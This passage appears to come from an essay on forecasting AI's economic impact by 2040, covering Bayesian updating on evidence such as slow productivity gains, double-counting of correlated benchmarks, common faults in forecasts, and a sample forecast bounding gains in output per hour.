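The overall chance is the product of the first two terms, summed over all levels. This makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

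Suppose a forecaster adopts the experts' probabilities and groups them into level 8 or lower, level 9, and level 10. She considers three possible observations, starting from the same probabilities each time. The chances in the table are made up, but they follow from the arguments about diffusion and AI research.

| | Level 8 or lower | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 65% | 24% | 11% |
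| Chance of only slow gains by late 2026 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| **Probability after seeing this** | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Chance of still no clear gains by 2035 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| **Probability after seeing this** | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Chance that AI progress reaches four times its old rate by late 2027 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **Probability after seeing this** | 24% | 35% | 41% |

Slow gains by 2026 barely change her mind, because she would expect a slow start at every level. She learns very little about 2040 from a sceptic who correctly says that AI "still hasn't shown up in the statistics". She learns just as little from an enthusiast who says that electricity also started slowly, because so did many inventions that never mattered much.

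The same lack of gains would be much stronger evidence in 2035, when she would expect a level 9 impact to be visible. She thinks level 10 is more likely than level 9 to produce no clear gains by then, because people could lose control of AI without an economic boom first.

A fourfold acceleration of AI progress would raise her probability of level 10 from 11% to 41%, because she thinks such an acceleration is ten times as likely if AI is heading for level 10 as if it is heading for level 8 or lower. Before she gets the result, she gives the acceleration about a 14% chance. If it doesn't happen, her probability of level 10 should fall to about 6%, since an estimate that would rise if the acceleration happened has to fall if it doesn't.

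Slow gains in 2026 should greatly lower a forecaster's probability of explosive growth by 2027, because such gains would be unlikely if that forecast were right. They can leave the probability of explosive growth by 2040 almost unchanged. But a forecaster who keeps moving the date back should lower her overall probability of explosive growth each time.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice. METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an AI company's own tests all go up when one good model comes out. Suppose each result is three times as likely if AI is heading for level 10 as it would be if AI were heading for level 8 or lower, and consider only those two possibilities. If the results were independent, together they would multiply the odds of level 10 by 27, raising its probability from 14% to 82%. If all three measure the same improvement, they should multiply the odds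 by only about three, which gives 34%.

### Faults to check for

Some forecasts give no date and instead use a word like "eventually", or make a claim their author could still defend whatever happens in the next 20 years. A reader can test for this by asking when the author would admit to being wrong. A missing date makes both low and high estimates hard to disprove.

*A changed measure.* The evidence is in one unit and the conclusion in another, as when someone begins with test scores and ends with living standards. This happens easily. In the panel's explanations, one participant judged AI by its effect on geopolitics and another by what it could sell to the average citizen, so they could give different levels without disagreeing about the facts.

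A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses for comparison. If every case in it had the same result, the forecaster may have chosen the cases to fit a conclusion. Someone who compares AI with steam, electricity and computers, for example, has picked three technologies already famous for their impact. If people once expected as much from ten technologies, and only these three met the expectation, the comparison supports a 30% chance of a large impact, not a near certainty. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by writing down their rule for choosing cases before looking at how the cases turned out.

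It is a mistake to treat adoption as impact, because counts of users, hours or spending don't measure what changed as a result. The median expert in 2025 expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. If AI saves 27% of the labour in those hours, as in the early experiments, total factor productivity rises by about 3.2%, and output per hour by about 4.9% once firms have invested in response. That is half an internet-sized gain. If AI saves only 10% with the same adoption, output per hour rises by about 1.8%.

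Some forecasts put a ceiling on AI's impact only because nothing so large has happened before. By Silver's pattern of rarity, a level-10 event comes about once in ten thousand years, so the chance of one in the 14 years to 2040 is roughly 0.14%. The experts' 11% is about 80 times higher. They may be wrong, but a critic has to answer their specific arguments about AI, because the past contains no machine that could do research. An expert who gives 11% should also be able to say which evidence raised the estimate so far above the historical rate.

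A single number for "impact" combines good and bad outcomes, so it doesn't show whether people are better off. The institute's phrase "net impact" is also ambiguous, since a participant who expected great benefits and equally great harm could have chosen a very low level or a very high one. In the 2026 survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts, although the superforecasters put AI at a slightly lower level.

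The Forecasting Research Institute later asked about harms and benefits separately, which is a better approach because someone could reasonably give high probabilities to both. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, among other dangers. The next survey, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers gains such as longer lives.

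### A statement of bounds

A forecaster who wants to avoid these faults might measure AI's impact by output per hour in the United States. For her lower bound, she might assume that by 2040 AI saves 15% of the labour in a fifth of all working hours. This would raise output per hour by about 3% once firms have invested in response, and would require only slightly more use of AI than the experts expect by 2030.

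Her ceiling is 80%, roughly the gain if AI did all cognitive work for free and everyone it replaced moved to other jobs. To get there by 2040, AI would have to add about 4.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The experts' answers imply about a 20% chance that AI will outperform most professionals in office work by 2039. Firms would have little time left to reorganise, so she assumes that AI passes her ceiling in only a quarter of those cases, which gives 5%. The other probabilities are her own judgement, and another forecaster could fill them in differently. Her statement reads:

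If people stay in control of AI, there is an 85% chance that by the end of 2040 it will have raised output per hour worked in the United States by between 3% and 80%, compared with a world in which AI had stopped improving in 2021. That 85% consists of a 50% chance of a gain between 3% and 14%, which is internet-sized or smaller, and a 35% chance of a gain between 14% and 80%. There is also a 10% chance of a gain below 3% and a 5% chance of one above 80%. The chance that people lose control of AI by then is a separate 3%. These figures do not cover health, military power or who receives the gain. The chance of a gain above 80% should rise if AI progress reaches four times its earlier rate by late 2027. The chance of a gain below 3% should rise if most American firms use AI by 2032 and productivity growth is still no faster than before.
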